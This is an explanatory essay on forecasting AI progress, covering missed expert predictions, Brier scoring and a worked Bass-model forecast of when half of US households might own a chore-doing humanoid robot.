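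The clearest miss was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, by about 2050. AI solved one in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports a figure of 20 percent for 2030.

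Events forecast at 20 percent should happen one time in five, so a single occurrence does not refute the forecast. A fairer measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the 20 percent forecast scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who always answers 50 percent. Judging a forecaster requires the average score over many forecasts.

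Within three weeks of the survey's opening, AI had made most of the progress on software tasks that the 2026 panel expected by the end of the year. METR measures how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, so the forecast will probably be too low.

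Uptake can also exceed expectations. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, which reflects customers' spending. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, so scepticism about AI probably doesn't explain the error.

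### A forecast for a household robot

Forecasts about household robots are often impossible to check. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) quotes a prediction that "many homes" will have a humanoid, but probably not until 2030, and doesn't define "many". Brooks cites the head of a robot company who expects humanoids in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That forecast is easy to check, but it is very unlikely to come true. It would mean humanoids in about 13 million homes, and 1X says its factories can make 10,000 robots a year.

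A better forecast might read as follows:

*Suppose that by the start of 2030 a company has finished a robot that can unload a dishwasher, fold a basket of mixed washing and clear a living-room floor. It completes 99 in 100 of these chores in ordinary homes without help from anyone, there or elsewhere. Half of US households will then have such a robot, bought or rented, by about 2060.*

The start date, 2030, is an assumption, chosen to match Brooks's earliest date for an expensive robot that can get around almost any home. A family that hires a cleaning robot for an hour a week does not count, because the robot is not kept in the home. A national survey of household appliances could measure ownership, but someone other than the manufacturer would have to test the robot.

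The date is based on the averages that Kohli and colleagues found for household products, which took 8.3 years to reach substantial sales and another 19.6 to reach peak sales. At that pace, the robot's sales would peak in late 2057.

Suppose that 80 percent of households eventually get a robot. At peak sales, when just under half of those eventual buyers own one, about 39 percent of all households would have a robot. In the Bass model of innovators and imitators, the years from peak sales until a share F of eventual buyers own the product are:

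ln[(F + p/q) ÷ (1 − F)] ÷ (p + q)

Half of all households is 62.5 percent of the eventual buyers, so F is 0.625. With the average values of p and q for household products, the formula gives two more years, for a total of just under 30.

| Assumption | Fast case | Central case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished robot | Start of 2030 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2030 |
| Years to substantial sales | 2 | 8.3 | 10 |
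| Further years to peak sales | 12.7 | 19.6 | 32 |
| Households that eventually get one | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Further years to half of all households | 2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Half of US households | About 2047 | About 2060 | About 2081 |

The fast case assumes that companies already have customers and factories waiting when the robot is ready. Its 12.7 years to peak sales comes from the Bass model for a product with average p and q. Shortening only the wait for substantial sales would bring the central date forward to about 2054, and shortening only the time to peak, to about 2053.

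In the fast case, manufacturers that made 10,000 robots in the first year of substantial sales would need to increase output by nearly 80 percent a year to supply 66 million homes in time. If AI-run factories doubled output every six months from the day the robot was finished, half of homes could have one by 2037. The history of household products offers no precedent for that pace, but unlike earlier products, robots could help to build more robots.

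In the slow case, the robot takes as long as the microwave oven did to reach the market and then peak sales, and it appeals to fewer households. If fewer than half of households ever want one, as happened with separate freezers, ownership will never reach half. If the robot followed the dishwasher's history, ownership would reach half after 2130.

All three cases assume that the robot succeeds, because Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products. Someone who gives such a robot a 60 percent chance of success, and a 50 percent chance of being in half of homes by 2060 if it succeeds, should put the overall chance that half of homes have one by then at about 30 percent.

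### If the clock starts at a demonstration

The computer mouse came into wide use in the early 1990s. According to the dates in Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* (2013), that was close to 30 years after its invention, about 25 years after its first demonstration and less than ten years after it reached a personal computer.

The start date matters just as much for the robot forecast. In 2010 a research robot folded 50 towels out of 50. Treating that robot as a finished product and adding the same 30 years gives a forecast of robots in half of homes by 2040. Starting from November 2025, when a robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a home where it had not trained, moves the forecast to about 2056.

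Both calculations leave out the time it takes to turn a demonstration into a product, which varies widely. The Roomba went on sale 13 years after the Rug Warrior demonstration. If the laundry-folding robot took as long and then spread at the average rate, half of homes would have one by about 2060. Driverless cars took 31 years to get from a German motorway to a limited taxi service. A similar delay would push the date into the late 2070s.

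So the same demonstration supports dates more than 20 years apart. Starting from a finished product instead removes much of the engineering uncertainty, but the forecaster then has to wait for the product or, as here, assume a date for it.

### What should change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which measurable observations would make a forecaster reconsider. For AI in general, one of their examples is a system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. For a household robot, the most useful measurements would come from homes that the maker did not choose.

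*Unaided hours between failures* is the time a robot works, divided by the number of times its owner or a remote operator has to help. A robot that does 40 chores in four hours each day, and fails at one in a hundred, needs help about once every ten working hours. If independent tests found ten unaided hours in 2028, the start date and every later date would move two years earlier. If robots still needed help every hour in 2030, the condition would not have been met and the forecast would need a later start date.

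The number of homes with a robot would test the next stage. Sales of household products typically take off when 1.7 percent of potential buyers have one, or about 1.8 million homes here. In the central case, even substantial sales do not begin until 2038, so 1.8 million working robots in American homes by 2035 would show that the central case was too slow. Bookings and shipments to showrooms should not count towards that total.

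Repeat purchases show whether owners find a robot useful after the novelty has gone. NEO's rental plan has a six-month commitment, so the share of renters who keep paying in the seventh month would be much more informative than the 10,000 bookings. If most renters sent the robot back, a forecaster should lower the estimated chance of success, not just add a few years to the date.

A robot's price is useful evidence only when considered with how much work the robot does unaided. Fortune (2026) gives $35,000 as the current price of a factory humanoid, and NEO costs $20,000. By takeoff, the price of post-war household products had typically fallen to 63 percent of the launch price, which for NEO would be $12,600. A robot that sold for that much and worked ten hours between failures would be good evidence for the fast case, but a robot at half that price would not be if it was cheaper because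 its owner had to rescue it every hour.
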